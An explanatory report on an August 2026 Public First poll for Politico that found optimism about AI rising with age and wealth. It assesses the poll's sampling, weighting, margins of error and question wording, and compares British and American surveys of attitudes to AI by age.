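# The August 2026 Public First poll for Politico: age, wealth and optimism about AI

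## What the poll asked and found

In August 2026 the British research firm Public First gave the news organisation Politico the results of a survey on artificial intelligence (AI). Optimism about AI rose with age and with wealth. People aged 18 to 24 were the most negative, and said they worried about independent thinking and career prospects. They probably meant that relying on AI would leave people less able to think for themselves, and that AI would leave young people with worse jobs or none.

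No figures are available for this finding, including the results for each age and wealth band and the shares of 18 to 24s who named either worry. The exact wording of the optimism question and the poll's definition of "wealth" are also unavailable. It is unknown whether other answers in the same survey complicate the finding.

### The firm, the outlet and the client

Public First is a policy consultancy that runs opinion research for clients including charities, think tanks and news outlets. It belongs to the British Polling Council, an industry body that requires members to publish the question wording and tables behind poll results made public. Politico covers politics and policy, and has newsrooms in Washington, Brussels and London.

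When a firm is said to have "shared" a poll with an outlet, it is unclear who paid for it. Sometimes a news organisation commissions and pays for the poll, has a say in the questions and usually publishes first. In other cases a pollster or its client completes a survey for its own purposes, then offers the results to a journalist, who had no say in the questions and can only choose which answers to report. Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows* reported an American poll from the same month that was offered in this second way. The results came from Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal advocacy group, and the polling company Ipsos, and Groundwork's Alex Jacquez supplied the interpretation along with the figures. Neither arrangement makes a poll wrong, but the arrangement does affect which questions are asked and which answers are reported, since a survey can include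 dozens of questions and a news article has room for only a handful.

It is unclear how Politico and Public First divided the work on the poll. Public First titles its notices of work for the outlet "New Polling for POLITICO", which suggests that Politico commissioned the polling, but the notices do not identify who paid or who wrote the questions. By contrast, Public First's *New Polling for The King's Trust*, about a 2025 survey of 16 to 25 year olds on AI and work, opens by stating that the Trust, a youth charity, commissioned the survey.

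### Which survey it was

*New Polling for POLITICO* (Walkden, 2026), a notice listed on Public First's website on 20 August, describes the survey most likely to be the source of the AI finding. The firm questioned 2,007 UK adults online and anonymously between 13 and 17 August, and Politico featured the results. The firm, outlet and month all fit, but the notice does not mention AI.

This matters more because Public First polls for Politico repeatedly. Public First (2026) lists a UK poll of 2,003 adults for the outlet in early December 2025, and Walkden (2026), a notice also titled *New Polling for POLITICO*, covers 2,042 adults in February. The AI poll may not have been British, since the firm also polled in the United States, Canada, France and Germany in April 2026. The American sample in April was 2,007, the same as in the AI poll, so sample size alone can't identify the poll.

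The AI finding therefore probably comes from the August survey, but this is unconfirmed. The tables linked from the August notice would show whether it does, because pollsters print each question above its answers. The sampling and weighting details that follow describe the August survey. They apply to the AI finding only if it came from that survey.

### Sample and weighting

Most online surveys draw on an online panel, a pool of people who have agreed to answer surveys on the internet. In an opt-in panel, the members signed themselves up. For a British survey on AI in December 2025, the polling company Verian instead used a panel open only to people at a controlled sample of addresses from the Royal Mail's master list, a method that Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) calls relatively expensive. Walkden says only that the 2,007 respondents were surveyed "online", not how they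 were recruited.

However pollsters find respondents, they will get too many of some kinds of people and too few of others. They correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents for more and others for less so that the sample matches the population on chosen traits. For example, if a survey needed 75 men aged 18 to 24 to match the population but had only 50, each of them would count as one and a half people.

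Public First weighted the August survey by "interlocking age and gender", by region and by social grade. Interlocking means that the firm set a target for each combination of age and gender, such as women aged 18 to 24, instead of separate targets for age and gender. It weighted by region and social grade separately, so the whole sample could match the target for social grade while the 18 to 24s included too many or too few people from better-off households. Public First did not weight the August survey by education, although it did so in the King's Trust survey. The August sample could therefore meet every target and still have too many students among its young adults.

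Social grade is the British market research classification of households by occupation. It runs from A, for higher managerial and professional work, to E, which includes people who depend on state benefits. Published tables often merge some of the grades. YouGov, another British pollster, combined A and B in a political survey of August 2025 but listed C1, C2, D and E separately.

Each such column shows the results for a subgroup, which is one part of the sample. Subgroups can be much smaller than the headline sample suggests. YouGov's survey of 1,744 adults, for example, included 139 people aged 18 to 24, weighted to count as 190. The number of 18 to 24s in the Public First survey is unavailable, and so is the margin of error for that group, which is central to the finding.

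### What the missing wording would settle

"Optimism about AI" can mean several things, since a person may expect AI to help the economy but hurt their own career, or the reverse. In an earlier Public First survey, reported in Bhatti's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs*, people were more likely than not to think AI would make things better for them personally, for their careers, and for the economy and society, yet 66 percent also thought it likely to increase unemployment. Asking only about jobs would have made the same respondents look pessimistic. If the August question asked about society at large, the result is a judgement on AI's general effects. If it asked about respondents' own lives, the age pattern might partly reflect that retired people don't have to worry about their careers.

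"Most negative" is equally ambiguous. Pollsters often report a net score, which is the share of positive answers minus the share of negative ones. In an invented example, 50 percent of one group are optimistic and 40 percent are pessimistic, while in another, 20 percent are optimistic, 25 percent are pessimistic and the rest are undecided. The second group has the lower net score, minus 5 against plus 10, even though a much smaller share of it is pessimistic. A low score among young people could therefore mean that many are hostile to AI, or that few are optimistic and many are undecided.

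The trend also doesn't show how optimistic each age group is. Optimism could rise with age whether every group is hopeful on balance or every group is gloomy. It might rise steadily from one age group to the next, or jump once between the 18 to 24s and everyone else, which would make this a finding about one group more than about age.

"Wealth" could mean income, savings, home ownership or social grade, and these rank people differently. A retired couple who own their house outright and live on a small pension have property but little income, and if they receive only the state pension, they are in social grade E. A student living with a parent who is a senior manager may have no savings and almost no earnings but still belong to a grade A household. Public First must have recorded social grade, since it weighted by it, so "wealth" could mean grade here. The other three measures would have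 required separate questions. The Semafor report is easier to interpret on this point because it specifies income. In it, four in ten American workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19 percent of those earning under $50,000.

How the poll measured wealth also affects how to interpret the age result. Savings and housing wealth tend to build up over a working life, so if "wealth" meant either of them, richer respondents would also tend to be older, and the age and wealth results could largely reflect the same pattern. Social grade would overlap less with age.

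It is not known whether respondents picked their worries from a list or wrote them in their own words. A list makes answers easy to count, but it limits people to the options the researchers thought of and can prompt concerns they would not have raised themselves. "Independent thinking" sounds more like a listed option than a young respondent's own words, though that is a guess from the phrasing. The number of options each person could choose also matters, because a worry that ranks first when people can choose three may rank much lower when they can choose only one. Unless older respondents answered the same question, the result cannot show that these worries are specific to young people. People over 65 might name the loss of independent thinking just as often and still be more optimistic about AI overall.

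## How much a poll of this design can show about 18 to 24 year olds

The August survey had 2,007 respondents, but its result for young adults comes from a subgroup of probably roughly 200 to 300 people aged 18 to 24. The reliability of that result depends on where Public First found these people, how it weighted their answers and whether they answered honestly.

### How Public First made the poll

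The August respondents most likely came from an opt-in panel, since a firm that paid for a more expensive, randomly recruited panel would normally mention it, as Verian did. Companies recruit people for opt-in samples through social media advertisements, reward websites and sign-up pages, according to Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, a 2023 American study.

Pollsters often set quotas, which limit how many people from each group, such as women over 65, can take part. Walkden doesn't mention quotas for the August poll, but Public First seems to have used them before. In Public First's (2024) tables for a January survey, also of 2,007 UK adults, the 280 respondents aged 18 to 24 counted as 279 after weighting, and the 427 aged 65 and over counted as 421. Samples rarely come that close to their targets without some control over who takes part.

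Weighting then corrects any remaining mismatch. In January 2024 Public First did this by raking (iterative proportional fitting), which adjusts the weights to match one population total, then the next, and repeats the cycle because each adjustment disturbs the one before. It raked again for two 2026 polls on AI, described in Public First's *New polling for Tools for Humanity* and Walkden's *New Polling for Google UK* (2026). The targets were the same as in August, so it very probably raked the August data too.

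In an invented country, a fifth of adults are young and half of every age group belongs to the higher social grades. A sample of 100 people there has only ten young people, eight of them in the higher grades, and 90 older people, 42 of them in the higher grades. The sample has the right number of people in the higher grades, 50, but too few young people. Doubling the weight of the young, and shrinking everyone else's to keep the total at 100, corrects the age balance but raises the higher grades to 53.3. Scaling the higher grades back down to 50, and the lower grades up to 50, leaves the young at 19.3 instead of 20. Repeating both adjustments a few more times makes both totals almost exact.

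Raking has corrected the number of young people but hardly changed their mix of grades. The higher grades still account for about 78 percent of the young people's weight, when their true share is half.

In Verian's December 2025 poll, 49 of the 103 respondents aged 18 to 24 (48 percent) had a degree, compared with 22 percent in official figures. Verian corrected for this by weighting by education within age bands. The August poll was not weighted by education, so any similar surplus of graduates would have remained.

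The January 2024 tables, which Public First produced under British Polling Council rules, have a column for each age band, headed by the number of respondents before and after weighting. Anyone with the August tables could therefore use the real numbers in the calculations that follow.

### The margin of error for a small group

For a percentage p among n people drawn at random, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). About 19 in 20 such samples would give a percentage within that margin of the true figure. The margin is widest when p is 50 percent, where it is ±2.2 points for 2,007 people.

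People aged 18 to 24 made up about a tenth of adults in Verian's population figures, which would mean roughly 210 of the August respondents. The margin of error for a group of that size is ±6.8 points. Such a sample would also include roughly 480 people aged 65 and over, and the margin of error for the difference between the two groups is ±8 points. If 38 percent of the younger group and 45 percent of the older group were optimistic, the 7-point difference could be due to chance.

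The actual number of 18 to 24 year olds in the sample may be larger. With the January 2024 sample sizes, 280 young people and 427 in the comparison group, the margin of error would be ±5.9 percentage points for the young and ±7.5 for the gap between the two groups.

Net scores are noisier because one person switching from a positive to a negative answer changes the difference between the two counts by two. If a is the positive share, b the negative share and n the number of respondents, the margin of error is 1.96 × √((a + b − (a − b)²)/n). With 30 percent positive and 40 percent negative among 210 people, the net score of −10 has a margin of error of ±11 points, so the true figure could plausibly be −21 or just above zero. A gap in net scores between the youngest and oldest groups would need to exceed about 13 points to fall outside the margin of error.

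In the January 2024 tables, for example, Public First asked whether ordinary working people get their fair share of the nation's wealth. The net score was −11 among 18 to 24s, −25 among 25 to 34s and −29 among people aged 65 and over. The 18-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups exceeds its margin of error of ±13. The 14-point gap between the two youngest groups is no bigger than its margin, so the tables do not firmly establish that 18 to 24s differed from 25 to 34s.

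The August finding that 18 to 24s were "the most negative" depends on comparing them with the next age group up. Even if all six age bands held the same opinion, chance would put one of them last, and about one time in six it would be the youngest. Chance would make optimism rise at every step from youngest to oldest only about once in 720 surveys. If the August poll showed such a rise, that would be better evidence of an age effect than a modest gap between any two groups.

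Weighting widens all these margins because it makes some respondents count more than others. Statisticians measure the loss of precision with a design effect. Dividing the sample size by this number gives the size of an unweighted sample that would be equally precise. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 Americans, had a design effect of 1.68, so it was about as precise as an unweighted survey of 790. Its margin grows from ±2.7 points to about ±3.5. A YouGov poll on AI for CBS News in May 2026 had 2,064 respondents and a stated margin of ±2.7 points, compared with ±2.2 from the simple formula.

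With Annenberg's design effect, the margin for 210 young people would be ±8.8 percentage points. That is probably too pessimistic for Public First, whose weights barely changed the size of any age or grade group in January 2024. Verian had to correct more, counting each young graduate as about two-thirds of a person and each young non-graduate as more than two. That alone gives its 103 interviews with young people the precision of about 82, and widens the margin from ±9.7 to ±10.8.

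Public First usually reports social grade in four columns, which would divide 210 to 280 young people into groups averaging 50 to 70. YouGov (2025) warns readers not to use percentages based on fewer than 100 respondents, so the poll could hardly show whether wealth divides 18 to 24 year olds as it divides adults in general.

### False answers from supposed young people

The margin of error formula assumes that participants were chosen at random. Members of an opt-in panel chose to join, and the formula doesn't measure how they differ from people who would never sign up. Some are also not who they claim to be. Panels pay a small reward for each survey, which gives people a reason to rush through as many as possible and to give whatever answers seem least likely to end the interview.

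Pew Research Center compared three American opt-in samples with three panels recruited at random, and checked the answers against official figures. Among people aged 65 and over, the opt-in samples were wrong by 2.6 points on average. Among those aged 18 to 29, they were wrong by 11.2 points, about three times the error of the random panels for that age group.

In the opt-in samples, between 15 and 18 percent of respondents who gave their age as 18 to 29 reported receiving at least three of four government benefits in the past year. The true share is no more than 0.2 percent, according to official data. The most likely explanation is that many of these respondents were ticking "yes" to everything and were not young. One possible reason for the false ages is that the drop-down menu for year of birth listed recent years first, so claiming to be 20 took less scrolling than claiming to be 70.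 Weighting can't correct this because it relies on the ages people give.

The effect of false respondents on the AI result depends on the question. Suppose that 180 genuine young people are 30 percent optimistic and 50 percent pessimistic, and that 30 false respondents all pick the optimistic answer. The net score rises from −20 to −3, a bigger shift than the margin of error. The poll would then understate young people's pessimism, and the real age gap would be wider than reported. But if the survey asked "Are you worried about your career prospects?", the same 30 people would say yes and inflate the worry. The reasons young people gave may therefore be less reliable than their overall pessimism.

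In the best-known failure of this kind, a December 2023 poll by The Economist and YouGov suggested that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) recounts that the result made international news and was almost certainly wrong. When Pew put the question to its own random panel, the figure was about 3 percent, according to UnHerd. The polls also differed on more common opinions. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* notes that young people on Pew's panel were less conservative on abortion than those in the opt-in poll.

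A few dozen false respondents can make a rare view look common, but they can't create a large majority. They could account for a narrow lead for pessimism among 18 to 24 year olds, but probably not a wide one.

### The case for opt-in polls, and the random alternative

Pollsters who use opt-in panels point out that panels differ in quality. Enns, Goranson and colleagues, writing for the survey company Verasight, asked Verasight's panel the same questions Pew had used and reported smaller errors than in any of the opt-in samples Pew had tested. Verasight has a commercial interest in that result. Still, Pew surveyed only Americans, and the panel behind the August poll could be better or worse than those Pew tested.

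Quality checks also help, up to a point. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested several on 11,114 American respondents for Pew. One check used trap questions, such as whether respondents had ever visited the International Space Station, and one in ten said they had. Before any screening, 10 percent of respondents who gave their age as 18 to 29 answered "yes" to at least ten of 15 unrelated questions. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut that to 2 percent or less. An automated screening service did almost as well, but it flagged nearly half the sample. The older practice of removing people who finish too fast misses most false respondents. It is unknown which checks Public First used in August.

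The polling industry's main defence of opt-in polls is that they have often done well in elections. *The Accuracy of Measurements* reports that a task force of the American pollsters' association accepted this in 2013 but found the evidence less clear on other subjects. Errors can also cancel out in a national total, so a poll can get an election right and still be wrong about 18 to 24 year olds. In Mercer's unscreened sample, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris each had 48 percent of the 2024 presidential vote, which was right for Harris and two points low for Trump. Removing the people who failed the trap questions made the sample less accurate, putting Harris three points ahead. The genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, and false respondents who said they had voted for Trump had partly offset this.

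Verian's approach makes it much harder to pose as a new respondent, because only people living at selected addresses can join its panel. Verian also cites its election record, and believes its random sample gave the most accurate estimate of voting intentions before the 2024 general election. But people still decide whether to answer. Of the 5,803 panel members Verian invited to its December poll, 24 percent took part. Only 27 percent of those who took part had not voted in 2024, compared with 46 percent of the adult population, so Verian had to weight non-voters up heavily.

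It also interviewed only 103 young people, while Public First probably interviewed about 280. The larger sample narrows the margin of error by about four points, but in Pew's tests the average error for young adults was more than seven points larger in opt-in samples than in random panels. If the same is true of British panels, 103 young people drawn at random are better evidence than 280 from an opt-in panel.

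### How questions shape the answers

Honest respondents can also look hopeful or gloomy about AI depending on the question. Among Verian's 18 to 24s, 58 percent were confident that using AI increased their productivity and 14 percent were not, a net score of +44. In the same interview, 28 percent were confident that AI was being used responsibly and 54 percent were not, a net score of −26.

The answer options also affect the result. When the ONS, Britain's official statistics agency, asked adults in June 2026 whether AI would benefit them, 36 percent agreed, 27 percent disagreed and 37 percent chose neither. Without the middle option, many of the 37 percent would have had to agree or disagree, and the net score could have been very different even with the same underlying opinions.

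The order of the answers could also produce part of an age gap, because careless respondents tend to pick whatever comes first. Across 13 questions, Mercer found that moving an answer to the top raised its share by an average of 11 points among people who said they were 18 to 29 and by 3 points among people aged 65 and over. If the August survey always listed the pessimistic answers first, the youngest group would have appeared several points more pessimistic for that reason alone. Showing half the sample the answers in reverse order would have evened this out.

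Prompting can greatly increase the share of people who report a worry. When Verian asked 18 to 24 year olds about possible concerns one at a time, 65 percent were concerned about the accuracy of AI's results, 77 percent about AI replacing human judgement in critical decisions and 85 percent about people using AI irresponsibly. Few would have mentioned all three unprompted.

Sampling error also makes the ranking of worries uncertain. If 210 young people each picked one worry from a list, and 30 percent chose one worry and 22 percent another, the margin of error on that 8-point gap would be almost ±10 points, so the first would not be clearly ahead. A better design would give half the sample the list and ask the other half to type their worries in their own words, which would show how many young people mention independent thinking unprompted.

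## Other British surveys: are the young the most negative?

On most questions that British pollsters asked in 2026, young people were more hopeful about AI than older people, or about as worried. The clearest exception is a YouGov poll from June, in which 18 to 24 year olds were the keenest of any age group to get rid of generative AI, which produces text and images. That poll makes Public First's August result more believable, but the result is still the reverse of the usual British pattern.

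### Public First's larger poll

The best survey for checking the August result is one that Public First ran for Google between 20 March and 2 April 2026. Walkden puts the sample at 5,583 UK adults, nearly three times as many as in August. If 18 to 24s made up between a tenth and a seventh of the sample, as estimated for August, the Google poll included roughly 560 to 800 of them. Their margin of error would be about ±4 points, compared with ±6 or ±7 in August.

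The age results that Public First highlighted measure AI use. According to its report *Google's Economic Impact in the UK* (2026), 96 percent of 18 to 24s had tried an AI tool, compared with 88 percent of all adults. The report also found that 71 percent of 18 to 24s used one at least weekly in their personal lives, compared with 57 percent of all adults. Use is weak evidence of optimism, since a student may use a chatbot only because their classmates do. Any breakdown of attitudes by age would be in the polling tables that Public First published on 30 June, which could confirm or undermine the August finding better than any other British source.

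### Where the young are more hopeful

The strongest evidence against the August pattern comes from the ONS, which surveyed 3,510 adults between 3 and 28 June 2026. It selected them at random from people who had answered its earlier surveys. Among people aged 16 to 29, 47 percent agreed that AI would benefit them, compared with 45 percent of those aged 30 to 49, 28 percent of those aged 50 to 69 and 16 percent of those aged 70 and over.

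The 31-point gap between the youngest and oldest is too large to be due to chance. Even if only 300 respondents were under 30, the margin of error for that group would be about ±6 points, or ±7 with a design effect as large as Annenberg's.

However, the young have more reason to agree that "AI will benefit me". Retired people can't gain a better job or an easier course of study from AI, and 66 percent of the over-70s had not knowingly used it in the past year. A 75-year-old who disagrees with the statement may simply expect AI to make no difference to them.

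A June poll of UK voters by Freshwater Strategy for the London business newspaper City AM also contradicts the August result. City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* describes younger voters as the most optimistic about AI's potential benefits, but it gives no sample size and no figures for optimism by age, so the size of the gap is unknown. Among under-35s, 82 percent had used AI assistants such as ChatGPT, compared with 66 percent of all voters. Voters as a whole were almost evenly split, with 31 percent expecting AI to have a positive effect on the UK over the next three years and 28 percent a negative one.

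King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) has the largest recent sample of young people whose attitudes to AI have been published. The polling company Opinium questioned four groups in the second half of April: 2,000 members of the public aged 16 and over, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 506 employers. The margin of error for the 16 to 29s is about ±3 points before allowing for weighting.

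Among these young people, 46 percent were excited about new job opportunities from AI, compared with 28 percent of the public. When Opinium asked whether AI would create enough new jobs to make up for those lost, the young were almost evenly divided, with 42 percent agreeing and 45 percent disagreeing. Among the public, 28 percent agreed and 48 percent disagreed. Because the public sample includes some people under 30, the gap between young and old is probably wider than these figures suggest.

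Students were even more positive. Forty-seven percent thought AI was positive for the UK, compared with 28 percent of the public, and 43 percent thought it was positive for humanity, compared with 24 percent of the public.

Verian's random sample from December 2025 is small but allows a direct comparison between 18 to 24s and people aged 65 and over. In Verian's tables, net confidence that AI increased their productivity was +44 among the young and −2 among the oldest group, with 14 percent of the oldest confident and 16 percent not. Net confidence that AI was being used responsibly was −26 among the young and −40 among the oldest. The second gap could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the young are more negative.

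### Where the young are more negative

YouGov's June poll is the closest match for the August result because it reports the same age band. According to TechRadar's *It's not just you*, 55 percent of 18 to 24s would eliminate generative AI if they could, and 27 percent would not. Among all adults, 42 percent would eliminate it and 22 percent were undecided, which leaves 36 percent who would keep it. The net score in favour of keeping it was −28 among 18 to 24s and −6 among all adults. Support for eliminating it was lower in every older age group. YouGov also found that 48 percent of adults would oppose an AI data centre in their area and 20 percent would support one, with opposition strongest among the young.

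The polling company Deltapoll got more mixed results when it surveyed 2,055 UK adults between 12 and 15 June. In *AI: the growing UK pushback* (2026), Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues report that Generation Z, whose adult members are now mostly in their twenties, were more likely than older generations both to use AI regularly and to limit their use of it. Generation Z also saw more risks than benefits.

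Generation Z saw more risks than benefits in AI, but so did adults in general, by 52 percent to 34, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). *The Imminent Burst*, an article on the survey in the university's student newspaper, Roar News, reports that Millennials, the next-oldest generation, were the least uncomfortable with AI. This is consistent with lower optimism among the youngest adults, but not with optimism rising steadily with age.

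Limiting one's use is also a poor measure of hostility, because people who never use AI have nothing to limit, and they are mostly older. When Deltapoll asked people to pick words for how they felt about AI, Generation Z and Millennials tended to choose "confident" and "excited", while Boomers, born in the two decades after the Second World War, were more likely to choose "angry" and "nervous". Deltapoll's results suggest that the oldest respondents would have appeared the most negative if the August poll had measured optimism by asking about emotions.

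The most alarming result among young people is in the King's tracker, where 34 percent of students said AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest, compared with 28 percent of 16 to 29s, 22 percent of the public and 10 percent of employers. The other two statements Opinium offered were that AI will eliminate jobs but not that fast, and that it will create new jobs quickly enough for society to adapt.

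However, 31 percent of the public answered "don't know", compared with only 10 percent of students. Among people who chose one of the three statements, about 37 percent of students expected unrest, compared with 35 percent of 16 to 29s and 32 percent of the public, so the gap between students and the public shrinks from 12 points to about five. Students were also more likely than the public to choose the hopeful statement, by 24 percent to 16, so a headline about civil unrest gives only part of the difference between them.

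### Why the surveys disagree

Wording probably explains most of the disagreement. The ONS survey is the best evidence because the same people answered several questions in the same month. Young people were far more positive about benefiting personally from AI, but the ONS found no difference between age groups on whether AI brings more risks than benefits. Among all adults, 38 percent said more risks and 13 percent said more benefits.

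On health, the age pattern reversed. Fifteen percent of 16 to 29s thought AI could improve their access to healthcare, compared with 26 percent of people aged 70 and over. The oldest group was also more willing to trust AI with medical diagnoses and treatment decisions, by 29 percent to 13 percent. The sample and age bands were the same for these questions, so the reversal must be due to the subject. A pollster could therefore find optimism rising with age by asking mainly about hospitals, or falling with age by asking about work or study.

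Answers may also depend on what respondents take "AI" to mean. The ONS showed respondents a definition that included medical diagnostic tools, self-driving vehicles and facial recognition. YouGov asked about generative AI, which many young people know from coursework and from fake images on social media. Someone could want more of the technologies the ONS listed but no generative AI. No British pollster seems to have asked the same age groups about both, so this remains a guess.

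Another possible explanation is that young people expect AI to help them personally while harming society. One person in the Deltapoll survey wrote of AI that "although I use it every day I really wish it wasn't a thing". Anyone who feels that way could say in the ONS survey that AI will benefit them and still favour getting rid of it in YouGov's. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the King's students were more positive than the public about AI's effect on the country and on humanity. Students are not typical of all young people, though, and on the question about new job opportunities they were ten points more excited than 16 to 29s in general.

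#### People with no opinion

Counting older people who have no view on AI can make the young look unusually worried. In Verian's survey, 85 percent of 18 to 24s were concerned about people using AI irresponsibly, compared with 71 percent of those aged 65 and over. But 23 percent of the older group had never heard of tools such as ChatGPT, and Verian included these people in the percentages without recording their concerns. Among older people who had heard of the tools, about 93 percent were concerned, more than among the young. Similarly, 77 percent of the young and 70 percent of the older group were concerned about AI replacing human judgement in critical decisions, but the older figure rises to 92 percent when people who had never heard of the tools are excluded.

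Public First's August result could partly reflect this effect if Public First ranked age groups by the share who were pessimistic. The effect would probably be smaller than in Verian's poll, because awareness of AI has had time to grow since December.

#### Age bands

The ONS and King's group people aged 16 to 29 together, which could hide a gloomier group of 18 to 24s, but that group is unlikely to be as gloomy as people over 50. People aged 18 to 24 make up about half of the band. If only 28 percent of them expected a benefit from AI, the same as among 50 to 69s, about 66 percent of the rest of the band would have to expect one. If they matched the over-70s at 16 percent, the rest would have to reach about 78 percent. Neither is plausible when the figure for 30 to 49s was 45 percent.

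The age band matters more in the City AM poll, if its "younger voters" are everyone under 35. If half of 25 to 34s were optimistic but only 30 percent of 18 to 24s, the combined figure would be about 42 percent, which might still be the highest of any age group. City AM and Public First could then both be right about the youngest adults, but their results would still conflict on whether optimism rises with age overall.

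Verian's narrower age bands suggest how large such a dip might be. On productivity, 25 to 34-year-olds had a net score of +57, 13 points above 18 to 24-year-olds. The two groups were level on whether AI was being used responsibly. The 13-point gap is within the margin of error for a sample with 103 young people. Both groups scored far higher than the over-65s.

#### Sampling

Whether surveys find the young positive or negative about AI often varies with the question, but not consistently with the type of sample. The ONS and Verian recruited people at random, and both found the young more positive about what AI would do for them. YouGov, which uses an opt-in panel, found them the most hostile. Opt-in panels could attract unusually negative young people, or false respondents could distort the results, but Opinium also normally relies on an online panel, and it found young people more hopeful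 than the public about new jobs.

Sampling could still have affected the size of the gaps. The ONS drew its sample from people who had already completed one of its surveys, and young people willing to answer a second official questionnaire may be less disaffected than those who aren't. The ONS warns that its estimates for younger adults are less certain because fewer of them take part.

### Careers and independent thinking

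These surveys also help show whether young people's two worries are specific to them, which the August result leaves open. People in their 30s and 40s share the career worry. In the ONS survey, 47 percent of 16 to 29s and 49 percent of 30 to 49s thought AI could put their job at risk, compared with 24 percent of 50 to 69s and 4 percent of over-70s, most of whom don't work. Similarly, 31 percent of the youngest group and 35 percent of 30 to 49s feared that AI could reduce their income.

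Young people do expect more upheaval in their own working lives. In the King's tracker, 44 percent of workers aged 16 to 29 thought AI was likely to force them to retrain for another career, compared with 36 percent of those aged 30 to 44 and 16 percent of those aged 45 to 64. Retraining is not necessarily bad, though, and a 20-year-old has far more years in which it could happen.

When Opinium asked about the prospects of young people in general, the young were slightly less gloomy than the public as a whole. Forty-five percent of the public thought AI would leave today's young people worse off than their parents' generation in finding and keeping a job, compared with 40 percent of 16 to 29s and 37 percent of students. Half of parents with children under 30 were worried about what AI would do to their child's career, and 15 percent were excited. Worry about young people's careers could therefore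 come from respondents of any age.

The worry that AI weakens independent thinking is also widespread. Opinium asked half of its public sample about people in general and the other half about themselves. Sixty percent of the first half thought AI tools were making people worse at thinking for themselves, but only 27 percent of the second half thought this was happening to them. A high figure for this worry among young people in the Public First poll would therefore be unremarkable, unless they were asked about their own thinking.

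Female students were more negative than male students about AI's effect on their own ability to think. Among women, 46 percent thought AI was making it worse and 26 percent thought it was making it better. Among men, 28 percent said worse and 41 percent said better. A sample of 18 to 24s with too many women or too many men could therefore give quite different results. Public First's interlocking targets reduce this risk.

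The two worries therefore probably do not set 18 to 24s apart from everyone else. Young people may have named the same concerns as older people, and may differ more in how much good they expect AI to do or how soon they expect to feel its effects.

### Before and after August

Public First's older surveys do not show that young people were once clearly hopeful about AI and have since changed their minds. In *What does the public think about AI?* (2024), Dupont, Ali and colleagues report that a majority of under-35s would be interested in trying an AI tutor or personal assistant, and that younger adults were more willing than older ones to use such tools. But wanting to try a product is different from being optimistic about its effects, and the young already expected more disruption. When asked to rate from 0 to 10 how likely it was that AI or a robot could do their job as well as them within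 20 years, 18 to 24s gave an average of 5.2, compared with 3.0 among people aged 65 and over.

Among all adults, curiosity was the most common feeling about AI in both the 2023 and 2024 surveys. Respondents were about a fifth more likely to choose negative emotions in 2024 than in 2023. Still, 53 percent were optimistic about the effect of technology in general on the economy and society, and 16 percent were pessimistic.

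In the ONS series, the share of adults who disagreed that AI would benefit them rose from 14 percent in November 2023 to 20 percent in August 2025 and 27 percent in June 2026. The share who agreed fell only from 38 to 36 percent, so the rise in disagreement came mainly from a fall in the share who were undecided. Public First conducted its August poll while opinion was becoming more negative.

Concern continued to rise in the autumn. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in September, after a week of public warnings about the technology, and Ipsos (2026) reported that British anxiety about technology had reached a record level. In October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons used AI every week despite their concerns, especially about privacy and trust. The polling company Focaldata described AI as a subject that could split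 voters in *AI as the next political divide* (2026), a guest post on Sam Freedman's politics newsletter.

The headline results are for the public as a whole, so it is unclear whether the age pattern held during those months. A national rise in worry could have come from any age group. If it came mostly from older people, the gap that Public First found in August would have narrowed or disappeared.

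The table compares the youngest group in each survey with the oldest, or with all respondents where the pollster highlighted only that comparison.

| Survey | Question | Youngest group | Oldest group, or all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Google, March to April 2026 | Uses AI weekly in personal life | 71% (18–24) | 57% (all adults) |
| King's College London, April 2026 | Excited about new jobs from AI | 46% (16–29) | 28% (all aged 16+) |
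| King's College London, April 2026 | Expects job losses to cause civil unrest | 28% (16–29) | 22% (all aged 16+) |
| ONS, June 2026 | AI will benefit me | 47% (16–29) | 16% (70+) |
| ONS, June 2026 | AI could improve my access to healthcare | 15% (16–29) | 26% (70+) |
| ONS, June 2026 | AI has more risks than benefits | No age difference | No age difference |
| Devlin and colleagues, June 2026 | Words chosen for feelings about AI | "Confident", "excited" (Generation Z) | "Angry", "nervous" (Boomers) |
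| City AM, June 2026 | Optimism about AI's benefits | Highest | Lower, no figure given |
| YouGov in TechRadar, June 2026 | Would eliminate generative AI | 55% (18–24) | 42% (all adults) |
| Verian, December 2025 | Confident that AI increases own productivity | 58% (18–24) | 14% (65+) |

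## Surveys repeated over time: when young people turned against AI

A single poll such as Public First's cannot show whether young people have changed their minds about AI. To detect that, pollsters have to ask similar samples the same question over several years, and the most useful series with results by age are American. In the longest of them, under-30s were the least worried age group in every survey from 2021 to 2025, though only narrowly by the end. By mid-2026 they were about as worried as everyone else, and on some other questions they were the most negative age group.

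### Pew's question on concern and excitement

Pew has asked Americans six times since November 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It recruits its panel at random and varies the order of the first two answers to even out order effects. Pew Research Center (2026) ran the latest survey from 22 to 28 June, with 3,488 adults and a margin of error of ±1.8 points for the whole sample.

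*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows the results by age. Each cell in the table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited, followed by the percentage who were more excited than concerned.

| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31 / 25 | 34 / 21 | 41 / 13 | 43 / 11 |
| December 2022 | 29 / 19 | 34 / 18 | 43 / 14 | 45 / 10 |
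| July–August 2023 | 42 / 17 | 48 / 13 | 59 / 7 | 61 / 4 |
| August 2024 | 39 / 19 | 47 / 14 | 56 / 7 | 59 / 4 |
| June 2025 | 47 / 14 | 48 / 15 | 52 / 7 | 56 / 4 |
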